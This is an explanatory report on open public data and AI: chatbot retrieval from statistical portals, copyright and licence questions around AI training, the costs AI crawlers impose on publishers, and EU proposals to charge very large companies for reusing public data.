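| Measure | Food insecurity, not age-adjusted | Confusing it with the adjusted figure, 20.3% |
| Place | Wayne County, Michigan; county code 26163 | Using another state's Wayne County |
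| Year of data | 2022 | Looking in the wrong release |
| Year of release | 2024 | Treating the figure as describing 2024 |
| Method | Statistical estimate based on a national survey | Treating it as a full count |
| Source | CDC PLACES, with a link to the record | Citing an altered copy |
| Status | Version number and date of last change | Repeating a figure after a correction |

The publisher can also put the most important details in a sentence: "In 2022 an estimated 19.4% of adults in Wayne County, Michigan, were food insecure (CDC PLACES, 2024 release, not age-adjusted)." A web crawl is much more likely to keep that sentence intact than to keep a table together with its notes. The publisher can disclose an undercount in either format, but this doesn't correct it.

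### Connecting a chatbot to a data portal

Even a well-described figure goes out of date once it is in a model's training data. Retrieval avoids this by fetching the current figure. In April 2026 the non-profit Open Knowledge Foundation was doubtful about adding chatbots to data portals. Its *An honest reflection on the integration of LLMs into open data portals* (2026) argued that generated text is not trustworthy when people need factual answers. The foundation's *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* describes how it then tried to build something better with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay.

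The pilots used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting models to other software. The publisher runs a small program, called an MCP server, that offers the model a list of tools. Each tool has a written description of what it does and what information it needs. With the PLACES data, for example, the process would be:

1. A user asks what share of adults in Wayne County, Michigan, were food insecure in 2022.
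2. The model reads the tool descriptions and chooses one that fetches PLACES data.
3. It fills in the year, the measure and the county.
4. The server turns these into a query and sends it to the CDC's database.
5. The database returns the record, and the model writes an answer that names the source.

The model translates the question into a query, and the number comes from the publisher. Mendoza and colleagues built servers like this for both of their datasets and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4. They report that overall accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. With the connection, Claude answered all ten PLACES questions correctly, and 89.5% of its answers were correct on 19 spending questions that the server's tools covered.

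The tools did not cover three more questions, and on these the connection sometimes made the results worse. Claude had previously said that it could not find the data, but with the server running it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer. This error is harder for a user to spot because the number comes from an official database.

In the Latin American pilots, explaining the data took longer than writing the software. Brazil chose a dataset on parliamentary amendments, through which legislators direct public spending, and Uruguay chose its national energy figures. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026), someone who knew the data had to specify, for example, whether energy "imports" include energy that only passes through the country. In one test, the system attributed a change in Uruguay's figures to "climate factors", although the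 dataset contained nothing about the climate. The explanation sounded reasonable, and only a reviewer who knew the data could tell that the dataset didn't support it.

The pilots avoided much of the problem of choosing a dataset because each government had picked the data in advance. A national portal may hold tens of thousands of datasets with similar titles. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) shows how a simple request for growth and inflation in the G7 countries could lead to about 20 sources and several definitions of each indicator. The IMF's system, also called StatGPT, turns questions into database queries, and its developers say it returns the exact published figure "every time". An exact figure can still mislead the user if the system queried the wrong series.

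Better descriptions make the right dataset easier to find. *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (Simperl, 2026) reports a test on 255 datasets from London's data portal. The right dataset came first in the results about 20% more often when AI-written descriptions replaced the publishers' own. Simperl still considers dataset search an open challenge.

Retrieval can also return an old version. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes how an outdated document can override a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. A portal that keeps old releases online for researchers therefore needs to mark them clearly as replaced.

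Open Knowledge Foundation's *New Field Guide* (2026) summarises the foundation's later advice to separate facts from interpretation in each answer and check any arithmetic. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) adds that the foundation will propose a standard citation format so that users of any AI tool can open the original record. A citation would let a user check Uruguay's energy figures, but the answer about "climate factors" could also have cited the right dataset.

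## Do open licences still bind once data is used for training?

Many open licences make a link to the original record a condition of using the data, and such a link also helps a chatbot's users. Whether a company training on the data must meet this or any other condition depends mainly on whether it needed the licence. If the law already allows the company to copy the data, the company does not need permission and can ignore the licence's terms.

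### When a developer needs permission

Training involves copying. The developer downloads the data, stores it, and copies it again while preparing and running the training program. Copyright normally lets an owner forbid this copying, and an open licence permits it on certain conditions.

Often the law already allows data to be used for training without a licence. Copyright does not protect bare facts such as the unemployment rate, although the EU and Britain have a database right that can protect a collection of facts if assembling it took substantial investment. Most countries also have exceptions that allow some copying without the owner's consent. Creative Commons licences and the UK's Open Government Licence leave these exceptions intact.

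The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Creative Commons has said since 2021 that its licences do not count as reservations. If Article 4 covers AI training, a company in the EU could therefore train on a CC BY-NC photograph that has no separate opt-out, even though the licence prohibits commercial use.

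The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers training. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who advises the judges, thinks it usually does. His opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* treats training as copying that the exception can permit. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he requires the developer to have had lawful access, which excludes pirate sites. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. They may also not rule on training at all, because Szpunar considers those questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the Hungarian publisher's articles.

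A year earlier, a regional court in Munich had read the exception more narrowly. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, LG München I (2025) held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes to compile training data but not those it makes during training. The case has gone to appeal.

| Place | Main rule on copying for AI training | Do licence conditions bind a company? |
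|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, which courts judge case by case | Only if the use is not fair |
| European Union | Article 4 permits mining unless the owner opts out | Probably only if the owner has opted out; disputed |
| United Kingdom | The mining exception covers only non-commercial research | Usually, if the copying takes place in Britain |

In its 2025 guidance on AI training, Creative Commons tells developers to check first whether copyright requires permission, and to apply the licence conditions only if it does. It has also resisted calls to extend copyright as a defence against AI companies, because stronger rights would also restrict researchers and libraries.

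### Attribution

CC BY accepts any reasonable method of attribution, such as a link to a page that lists the credits, and the Open Government Licence allows the same when listing many public bodies would be impractical. Even a developer using Common Corpus, which has 517 million documents, could therefore comply with a single link to a list of its datasets, provided the datasets had kept their own credits. The list would also reveal what the company trained on, which most large developers have avoided disclosing in their training summaries.

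A credits page would be little help to someone checking an answer. The model does not store the source of each fact, so the page could not show which source a particular sentence was based on.

The wording of the licence determines whether training triggers the duty to credit the source. Under CC BY, the duty applies when someone shares the material with the public. A company that copies a dataset onto its own computers and trains a model there has not shared anything. It would owe credit if it published the dataset, if its chatbot reproduced a substantial passage, or if it released a model that legally counted as containing a copy.

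The Open Government Licence requires users to acknowledge the source in their "product or application" when they copy, adapt or exploit the information. A chatbot is an application, so if the AI company needed the licence, Britain's statistics office has a better claim to credit than a blogger who uses CC BY. But to enforce the condition, the office would have to show that its table was in the training data, and the Hungarian publisher's case suggests how hard that is.

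Attribution is easier to apply to retrieval than to training, and the law may also be stricter about retrieval. KIberblick reports that Szpunar sees limits on chatbots that fetch press articles and retell them. His analysis concerns a special right of press publishers, which a statistics office does not have, but he also examines whether retrieval and the resulting answer copy the original.

### Share-alike

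CC BY-SA, the licence Wikipedia uses, requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to license it under the same terms. If a model were an adaptation of its training data, a company that released a model trained on Wikipedia would have to let everyone reuse and modify that model.

A model does not fit the Creative Commons definition of an adaptation well. An adaptation must itself be subject to copyright, and must change the original in a way that requires the owner's permission. A model is a set of numbers produced by an algorithm, so it may not attract copyright at all, and most of its training documents cannot be recovered from it. Treating models as adaptations would also have the odd result that nobody could release a model trained on both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA text, because each licence would require the whole model to carry its own terms.

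The argument for share-alike is stronger when a model has memorised a work. In July 2026 LG München I (2026) ordered the AI music company Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a British journalists' union, reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a compressed picture or song with some loss of detail. The court concluded that the model contained copies of the songs because users could get them back out. An English court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

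Neither case involved an open licence. The Munich reasoning would probably apply only to the passages of share-alike text that a model can reproduce. A Wikipedia article that a model can reproduce, for example, might count as a copy inside the model.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could still argue that it has never shared the model and so has no duty to license it. That argument is weaker in Munich, where the court treated offering Suno's model as a communication to the public.

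Most developers seem to act as if the share-alike condition does not apply, since share-alike datasets in the audit described earlier rarely led to share-alike models. Some may have concluded that a model is not an adaptation, but the audit cannot distinguish them from developers who never read the licence.

### Non-commercial terms

Suppose a university gathers voice recordings their owners released under CC BY-NC and publishes them as a dataset, and a company then trains a product on it. The university has complied with the licence. The company gets no wider rights from the university, because a Creative Commons licence gives each recipient permission directly from the owner, on the original terms. The company therefore needs an exception of its own, such as fair use or Article 4.

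The non-commercial condition in CC BY-NC covers copying as well as sharing, so it still applies when a model is trained in private. Under Creative Commons' guidance, the condition applies at every stage that needs permission, from copying the data to sharing the finished model.

The company might do better to let the university train the model as well. If the university released that model for any use, the company could use it without ever copying the recordings. The owners of the recordings would have to show that the model contained them, or that the university's purpose had been commercial. Critics call arrangements like this "data laundering".

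### Kneschke v LAION

The leading European case on such arrangements concerns LAION, a German non-profit that published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's announcement, LAION took the links from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images in 2021, and used software to check whether each caption matched its image. It kept the links and captions for the matching pairs, but not the images.

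One of the downloads was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke. The preview was publicly available but not openly licensed, and the stock agency that displayed it had banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued to stop the copying.

The appeal court in Hamburg rejected the claim in December 2025, relying on both German exceptions for text and data mining. The general exception requires an owner's opt-out to be machine-readable, and Kneschke had not shown that a ban written in ordinary language met that test in 2021. This reasoning may not help a developer now, because current software can read such a ban easily.

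The court's second ground was the research exception, which Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* traces to Article 3 of the directive. The judges regarded building the dataset as applied research. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), explains that commercial use of the dataset by others made no difference because no company had a decisive influence over LAION. Whether a company has such influence could be hard to determine. Stability AI, for example, helped to fund the dataset and trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of it.

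Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, which requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

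*Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported a few days later that the German court was poised to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which would probably delay a final answer by more than a year. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December as the date of the court's decision.

Even if LAION won completely, the ruling would protect only LAION, which built the dataset. A company that uses the dataset's links to download the pictures makes its own copies, and cannot rely on LAION's research exception to justify them.

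### Thomson Reuters v Ross

In the United States, anyone may copy a court's judgment, but not necessarily the notes a publisher adds to it. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal search service whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of each point of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence built a rival service that answered questions with passages from about ten million copyright-free judgments.

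The dispute was about how Ross trained its search engine. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

A trial judge examined 2,830 of the headnotes and found that, for 2,243 of them, the memo's question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the judgment that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross's use was not fair because it served a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and Ross aimed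 to compete directly with Westlaw.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the principle that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The concern is reasonable. Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, and a monopoly on a sentence written that way comes close to a monopoly on a statement of law. In this case, though, the judge had ruled only on headnotes that clearly differed from the judgments.

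Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it is bad for AI developers' fair use defence. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) listed reasons in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* why the case might not apply to chatbots: Ross's system generated no text, headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with most of its sources. The last of these seems the most important for public data. A chatbot trained on unemployment figures does not take customers from a statistics office, but one trained on a legal publisher's summaries might well take them from the publisher.

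In April 2026 the Third Circuit considered the case of UpCodes, a website that republished ASTM's private technical standards after building codes had incorporated them. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the court found this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes had copied the standards word for word, partly because the site showed people only what the law was. ASTM had also failed to prove that it lost business.

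Anyone compiling legal text has to separate judgments from publishers' notes, which may be under copyright. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project did this by blacking out the headnotes in volumes still under copyright. A web crawl that collects a judgment from a commercial site will also collect whatever the publisher has added.

### Why government text is considered low-risk

Compilers of training data often treat government text as one of their safest sources. Nguyen and colleagues give the fullest explanation, in defending their use of about 11 billion tokens from government websites other than US federal ones. They argue that governments usually publish this text for everyone to read, that most of it is announcements and other matters of public interest, and that copying it is unlikely to cost governments any sales. They took all or nearly all of each page, which can count against fair use,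 but argue that this does not decide the matter. They also give the dataset away.

The last argument would not help a company that sells access to its model. The point about sales also has exceptions, such as Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, which sells licences for its most detailed maps. A company that trained on those maps without paying would be taking something with a market price.

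The legal position also depends on which government wrote the text. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that only US federal works are generally free of copyright. US states can hold copyright in reports and maps, though not in their laws or judgments. In a 2020 case about Georgia's official legal code, the Supreme Court confirmed that nobody can hold copyright in what legislators and judges write as part of their duties.

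MixtureVitae's list of web addresses blurs this distinction. It treats sites that end in .gov as federal, but states, counties and cities use that ending too. It also includes government sites from Canada, Japan and many other countries where the state can hold copyright. Only some of those governments have issued open licences.

The team filtered out pages with phrases such as "All Rights Reserved". This helps catch photographs and reports that belong to outside firms, but a page without a notice can still be under copyright. Such filters can also discard open text, such as pages on gov.uk that carry a Crown copyright notice next to the open licence.

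### New conditions on AI use

Ordinary licences give publishers little control over training, so some publishers have tried to write conditions specifically for it. The National Archives, which publishes judgments from courts in England and Wales, lets anyone copy and republish them under its Open Justice Licence, even commercially. The licence does not cover computational analysis, such as searching or processing the collection in bulk. Anyone planning such analysis must apply for a separate, free licence and explain how they will protect the people named in the judgments.

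The restriction has a sensible purpose, because judgments describe crimes, divorces and illnesses, and software could assemble profiles of the people involved. But although the judgments are open for reprinting, the restriction makes them closer to controlled-access data for training.

The licence has legal force in Britain, where a company cannot rely on the text and data mining exception, but it is much weaker abroad. An American company could copy a judgment in the United States from another website that had lawfully republished it, then claim fair use. The National Archives can limit bulk downloads from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that its other licence allows others to share.

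In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed a gentler approach called CC signals, which are machine-readable requests that a publisher attaches to a collection of data. The original proposal included four signals. With each one, the publisher asks AI developers for credit, and three add something else: money or other support for the publisher, a contribution to the wider community that produced the data, or a requirement that the resulting AI system be open.

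The signals depend mostly on developers' goodwill. In the EU, an owner might combine a signal with an Article 4 opt-out, so that developers who ignored the request would also lose the exception. Elsewhere, a company that ignores a signal risks little more than its reputation. Because a voluntary request does not change the licence, the data stays open. If the requests became binding, only the request for credit alone would clearly fit the definition of open data. Compulsory payment would not fit it, and a requirement that the AI system be open would go further than share-alike, because the system may not be an adaptation of the data.

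### Language data and the CARE principles

Speakers of minority languages have a different reason to want conditions, because outsiders have often recorded their speech and stories without giving them any say in how the recordings were used. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance responded to the open data movement with the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes them as asserting collective as well as individual control over data. Copyright makes little room for collective control, because whoever owns a recording can release it under an irrevocable open licence without consulting other speakers.

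Several new licences try to put collective control into practice. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped to develop for African data, gives users in developing countries terms similar to CC BY-SA, while other users are expected to share benefits with the community. The Esethu licence, written for a collection of isiXhosa speech from South Africa, also favours African users, and the fees it charges outside companies go towards more data. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media uses a Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence, under which it decides who may use its recordings and expects the use to benefit Māori.

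| Scheme | Added condition | What gives it force | Is the data open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Archives licence | Approval for computational analysis | Copyright, mainly within Britain | Not for AI training |
| CC signals | Credit, support or an open AI system | Mostly goodwill | Yes, while the signals are voluntary |
| Nwulite Obodo | Benefit-sharing by users in richer countries | Copyright and contract | No |
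| Esethu | Payment by outside companies | Copyright and contract | No |
| Kaitiakitanga | The guardians' permission | Control of access, backed by copyright | No |

The African licences do not meet the definition because they treat users differently according to who or where they are. Their supporters would reply that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power, and that a community can reasonably prefer a fair licence to an open one. But it is hard to decide who speaks for the community. IsiXhosa has millions of speakers, and some may want every technology company to have the recordings so that its products work in their language.

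These licences have the same legal limits as the older ones. They can cover a recording but not the vocabulary or grammar in it, and a mining exception or fair use may allow the copying anyway. A contract can add some protection if users must accept its terms before downloading, but it generally binds only those who agreed to it, not someone who finds a copy elsewhere.

For this reason, controlling access is likely to protect a community better than the wording of a licence. Garrido-Merchán points out that technical arrangements govern AI resources alongside licences and norms, for example when an owner provides an interface instead of the files. Te Hiku Media can refuse to hand over its archive, and a company cannot train on recordings it does not have. But this protects only the archive, and companies can still train on Māori speech from other sources. OpenAI trained its speech recognition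 model Whisper on audio from the web, including 1,381 hours that it had classified as Māori, without needing anything from Te Hiku's collection.

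## Who pays for open data, and who profits?

Te Hiku Media can ask for something in return for its recordings because it controls access to them. A public body that publishes open data has largely given up that option. It can ask for credit, but it usually can't charge more than the cost of supplying a copy. It still has to pay for collecting and checking the data and for running the servers that deliver it, and AI companies' crawlers have increased the load on those servers.

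### What crawlers cost publishers

In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models.

Crawlers are also more expensive to serve than people. Wikimedia can deliver popular pages cheaply from copies in data centres near its readers, but a request for an obscure page has to go to one of its main data centres. Crawlers request more obscure pages because they work through everything, while people tend to read what others are reading. Bots made up about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, so on average a page view by a bot generated about three and a half times as much of that traffic as one by a person.

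Smaller publishers have less spare capacity. In April 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed the online archives where universities and research institutes store papers and data. More than 90% of the 66 that replied had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, and the bots often slowed the site or took it offline. In a study by the GLAM-E Lab, which works with museums, libraries and archives, 39 of 43 institutions had seen a recent increase in traffic. Of those, 27 blamed bots gathering AI training data.

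Both surveys probably overstate how common the problem is, because institutions with bot trouble have more reason to reply. It is also hard to tell who sent a bot or why. Some bots are set up to look like ordinary browsers, and others fetch pages for a search engine or to answer a chatbot user's question.

Few publishers have put a dollar figure on crawler traffic, but Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, has. In May 2024 one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files from the site, which cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth, or about $70 per terabyte. That amount would be trivial for an AI company but significant for a university library with no budget for it.

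The indirect costs may be larger. Engineers spend time identifying and blocking bots, and COAR warned that the defences also shut out ordinary readers and welcome programs, such as those that index research papers. In October 2025, Wikimedia reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it linked partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions without sending people to the site. It worries that fewer visitors could eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors.

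### FRED's machine users

Machines also access official statistics. FRED, a database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis opened in 1991, offers more than 800,000 economic data series from over 100 sources. Hart (2026) writes in a commentary, *The Fed's 35-year open data bet*, that "half of FRED's friends are now computers" and recommends the bank's response as a model for other agencies.

Not all of FRED's machine users are AI companies. Economists have fetched its figures with short programs for years, and a bank's forecasting software may request the same series every morning. The share of machine users therefore shows how people now get the data, but not how much of it ends up in AI models.

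The St. Louis Fed gives programs separate access to its data through an API. Each user registers for a free key, and the bank limits how many requests a key can make per minute. A newer version lets a program fetch all the series in a statistical release together, which should cost the bank less than serving hundreds of separate requests. The keys also let the bank identify its heaviest users.

As of 2025, the terms of use for FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database, prohibited using its content to train AI systems, so data under those terms was publicly available but not open. Some of FRED's series belong to private companies, such as S&P's house price index, and the bank cannot license those for every purpose. But most of the best-known series come from federal agencies that publish them without copyright. A company that wants to train on the American unemployment rate can download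 it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics instead.

### The paradox of open

Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski of the think tank Open Future coined the phrase "paradox of open" in 2021. They had supported open licences as a way to spread power, but came to think openness could also concentrate it.

The argument is that a company needs more than data to profit from it. Suppose a government gives the same archive to a university, a start-up and Google. All three have the same legal rights, but only Google has the computers, engineers and customers to train a large model on the archive and sell it to a billion people. When the data is free, most of the profit goes to whoever has these scarcer resources. Opening more data may then widen Google's lead, because each new archive is worth more to Google than to anyone else.

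In Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), Keller argues that public bodies should be able to respond to differences between re-users instead of "treating all re-users as functionally equivalent". He adds that demand from AI companies has raised operating costs for organisations that provide large amounts of data.

Who can afford to train a model on open data depends on the field. A leading language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which rules out nearly everyone. Weather models are much cheaper. Google trained GraphCast on 32 of its AI chips in about four weeks, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. Google has charged outside customers about $3.20 an hour for each chip of that type, so one such run would cost them roughly $70,000. The experiments before it would have cost much more, but a university or a national weather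 service could still afford to compete.

### What the public gets back

The usual reply to the paradox is that nobody loses the data when Google copies it. If serving one more user costs almost nothing, a price mainly keeps out people who would have benefited. This is a good reason not to charge for the information itself. It is a weaker reason to give everyone unlimited use of the servers, because heavy use can take up capacity that others need, as Wikimedia's experience shows.

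Free data can also help small firms more than large ones. In a 2022 study, the economist Abhishek Nagaraj compared regions with clear early images from the American Landsat satellites to similar regions where clouds or coverage gaps had spoiled the images. Clear images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries. They also raised the share of these discoveries made by small exploration companies from about 10% to 25%, probably because large mining companies could already afford their own surveys. The open protein models described earlier suggest that something similar can happen in AI.

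This evidence addresses only part of the argument. A small mining company could use a satellite image without a data centre, so the image itself was the scarce resource. For language models, the scarce resource is computing power, which free data does not provide.

The public recovers some of the value through taxes on AI companies and their employees, and through cheap or free services, including better weather forecasts. But neither benefit reliably reaches whoever paid for the data. An American company that profits from scanned French newspapers may pay most of its tax in the United States, and any tax it pays in France would go to the treasury, not to the library that did the scanning.

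The paradox is therefore a stronger argument for funding publishers than for restricting data. Three proposals or schemes are meant to raise that money from users. They charge for different things, which largely determines whether a company can avoid paying.

### Higher charges for very large companies in the EU

The Digital Omnibus, whose personal data provisions are discussed above, would also repeal the Open Data Directive and move its rules into the Data Act. In a post on the Eclipse Foundation's website, someone who helped negotiate the directive welcomes the move because the Data Act, as a regulation, applies in every member state without separate national laws, but calls two of the accompanying changes "consequential".

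Under the directive, reuse is normally free, though a public body may recover the marginal cost of supplying the data. The directive makes exceptions for bodies that have to earn much of their own income, and for libraries, museums and archives. *The Digital Omnibus and open data*, by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, explains how the European Commission's proposal would change these rules.

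- **Article 32q(6)** would let public bodies charge "very large enterprises" more than anyone else. The price could include the cost of collecting, producing and storing the data, plus a reasonable return on investment.
- **Article 32r(4)** would let public bodies set special conditions for those companies when they reuse the data.

Both the charges and the conditions would have to be proportionate and based on objective criteria. Under the preamble, the conditions could cover the purposes of reuse as well as fees. A public body could presumably let a large company show its documents in search results but not train a model on them.

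Suppose a ministry spends €4 million a year compiling a database of planning decisions, and supplying one more copy costs €500. Today it can charge Google no more than €500. Under Article 32q(6), if five very large companies wanted the database, the ministry might divide the €4 million among them and add a 5% return:

€4,000,000 × 1.05 ÷ 5 = €840,000 each

A start-up would still pay €500 or nothing. The proposal does not specify how to divide the costs, so another ministry could set a very different price for a similar database.

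It is also unclear which companies would count as very large. The clearest candidates are those the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act. The first designations, in 2023, covered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but no specialist AI company such as OpenAI. Public bodies could still treat such a company as very large because of its economic power or its ability to acquire data.

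### The Council's draft and its exemptions

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June 2026, keeps both changes but alters some details. The table compares the draft with the present law and the Commission's proposal.

| Issue | Present directive | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price | Free, or the marginal cost of supply | The same | The same, but may include extensive searches |
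| Price for very large companies | The same as for others | May include collection costs and a return | As the Commission proposed |
| Special conditions for them | None; conditions must not discriminate | Public bodies may set them | Publicly controlled companies may set them too |
| Who counts as very large | Not applicable | Judged by economic power, access to data or gatekeeper status | The same, but member states may specify further criteria |

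Czechia objected to the last change. In comments published by the Council of the EU, it asked that member states not write their own definitions, so that the rules would be the same everywhere. If definitions differed, a company might have to pay for data in Prague when equivalent data was free in Vienna.

The June draft also has a large exemption that has received little attention. Article 32q(7) keeps research data and "high-value datasets" free to reuse, even for large companies that could otherwise be charged more. High-value datasets are those the Commission has listed as especially useful, and they cover maps, the environment, weather, official statistics (including unemployment figures), company registers and transport. There are limited exceptions, such as for some publicly controlled companies. Publication terms for these datasets must also be compatible with open standard licences,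 which leaves little room for special conditions.

Much of the European data that AI companies are known to use would therefore stay free, even for Google. Public bodies could charge for material outside the list, such as the planning decisions, and for some controlled-access data, for which a separate article also allows higher fees for very large companies. The measure would raise modest income at best.

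### Can a public body charge for something others give away?

Any company charged a special price could try to get the data from somebody else. Suppose a ministry publishes its planning decisions under CC BY and asks Google to pay €840,000 to use them. A student downloads the file and posts a copy on Hugging Face, as the licence allows. Google can then use that copy under the same licence without paying.

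To prevent this, the ministry would need a custom licence that forbids the student from passing the file to a very large company. The data would then no longer be open for anyone, because the student could not share it freely. COMMUNIA points out that Wikimedia Commons accepts only standard open licences, so it would have to refuse the data. Researchers combining datasets from ten ministries might also have to reconcile ten sets of conditions. Even then, the licence might not bind Google, since a mining exception could allow it to copy the data without one.

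COMMUNIA proposes charging for the service without changing the licence. A ministry could sell Google fast access through an API while everyone, including Google, kept the same right to reuse the data. COMMUNIA's *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026) argues that charging "operates independently from licensing", so Article 32r(4) is unnecessary. Open Future likewise supports the higher charges and opposes the special conditions.

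This is right about charges for supplying data, but Article 32q(6) allows charges for reusing it. If Google owed the fee wherever it found the file, the fee would in effect be a licence condition. If Google owed it only when using the ministry's server, it could use the student's copy for free instead. The ministry could then sell only what the copy lacks, such as new decisions as they come in, reliable delivery and technical help. These may be worth paying for, but they are probably not worth €840,000.

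### The amendments in Parliament

The European Parliament has mostly focused on the licensing problem. In June 2026, its two lead committees, on industry and civil liberties, received a draft report that left Article 32r(4) unchanged, according to COMMUNIA's *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026). The same month, a draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) accepted that addressing the economic power of very large companies is legitimate, but warned against "fragmented licensing practices". COMMUNIA's *JURI rapporteur tries to save open government data* (2026) reports that the opinion would make open licences the default.

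The legal affairs draft kept the power to set special conditions. COMMUNIA considers this a contradiction, because a licence cannot permit free reuse for any purpose while some users have to follow different terms. In July more than 30 organisations signed COMMUNIA's *Open letter* (2026), which asked members of Parliament to protect standard licences. The think tank Open Future signed the letter but still welcomes the higher fees, as it explains in *Civil Society Calls on the European Parliament to Protect Open Licenses* (2026). *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EIFL, an organisation that works with libraries, sets proposed amendments beside the Commission's wording.

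Members then tabled more than 1,800 amendments to the whole Omnibus in the lead committees. *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation GFOSS, describes the amendments on public data. Members from the Socialists and Democrats, Renew, the Greens and the Left proposed deleting Article 32r(4). The centre-right European People's Party proposed keeping the paragraph but limiting it to higher charges. If all five groups vote for their own amendments, a large majority in Parliament will oppose special licence conditions.

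The draft report would also limit an older way for companies to profit from public collections. A library that cannot afford to scan its books may let a company do it in exchange for exclusive rights to use the scans. Under the present directive, such deals should "in general" last no longer than ten years, but COMMUNIA reports that many run longer without review and that they cover about 2 million public-domain books. The draft would limit the deals to ten years, or five for gatekeepers. It would still allow renewal if the library showed that it was strictly necessary, an option COMMUNIA wants Parliament to remove.

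These deals show why a simple rule against large companies could backfire. Some of the books might never have been scanned without a company's money. A few years of exclusivity may be a fair return for that funding, but it is harder to defend once the company has recovered its costs.

The Council was due to agree its position in June, but the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. The main disputes recorded in June were about trade secrets, cookies and cyber incident reporting, so the provisions on public data probably survived without major changes.

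Talks between Parliament and the Council should begin in 2027. The two seem likely to agree on higher charges and to argue over special conditions. Under the June draft, the rules on public data would apply 18 months after publication. Even if the EU published the law in the middle of 2027, a ministry could not charge Google more until about the start of 2029.

### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund asks companies that use genetic sequence data to pay according to their size and industry, regardless of which copy of the data they use. This data includes the public DNA archives used to train Evo 2. Many of the sequences come from plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries with diverse wildlife, while many of the companies that turn them into drugs, seeds and software are in wealthier countries.

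Countries have long been able to demand a share of the benefits when somebody takes a physical sample. Sequence data weakened that arrangement, because a company can download a gene's sequence from a public archive without visiting the country or asking its government. A separate agreement for each sequence would be impractical, since a model may learn from millions of them and a single product may draw on thousands.

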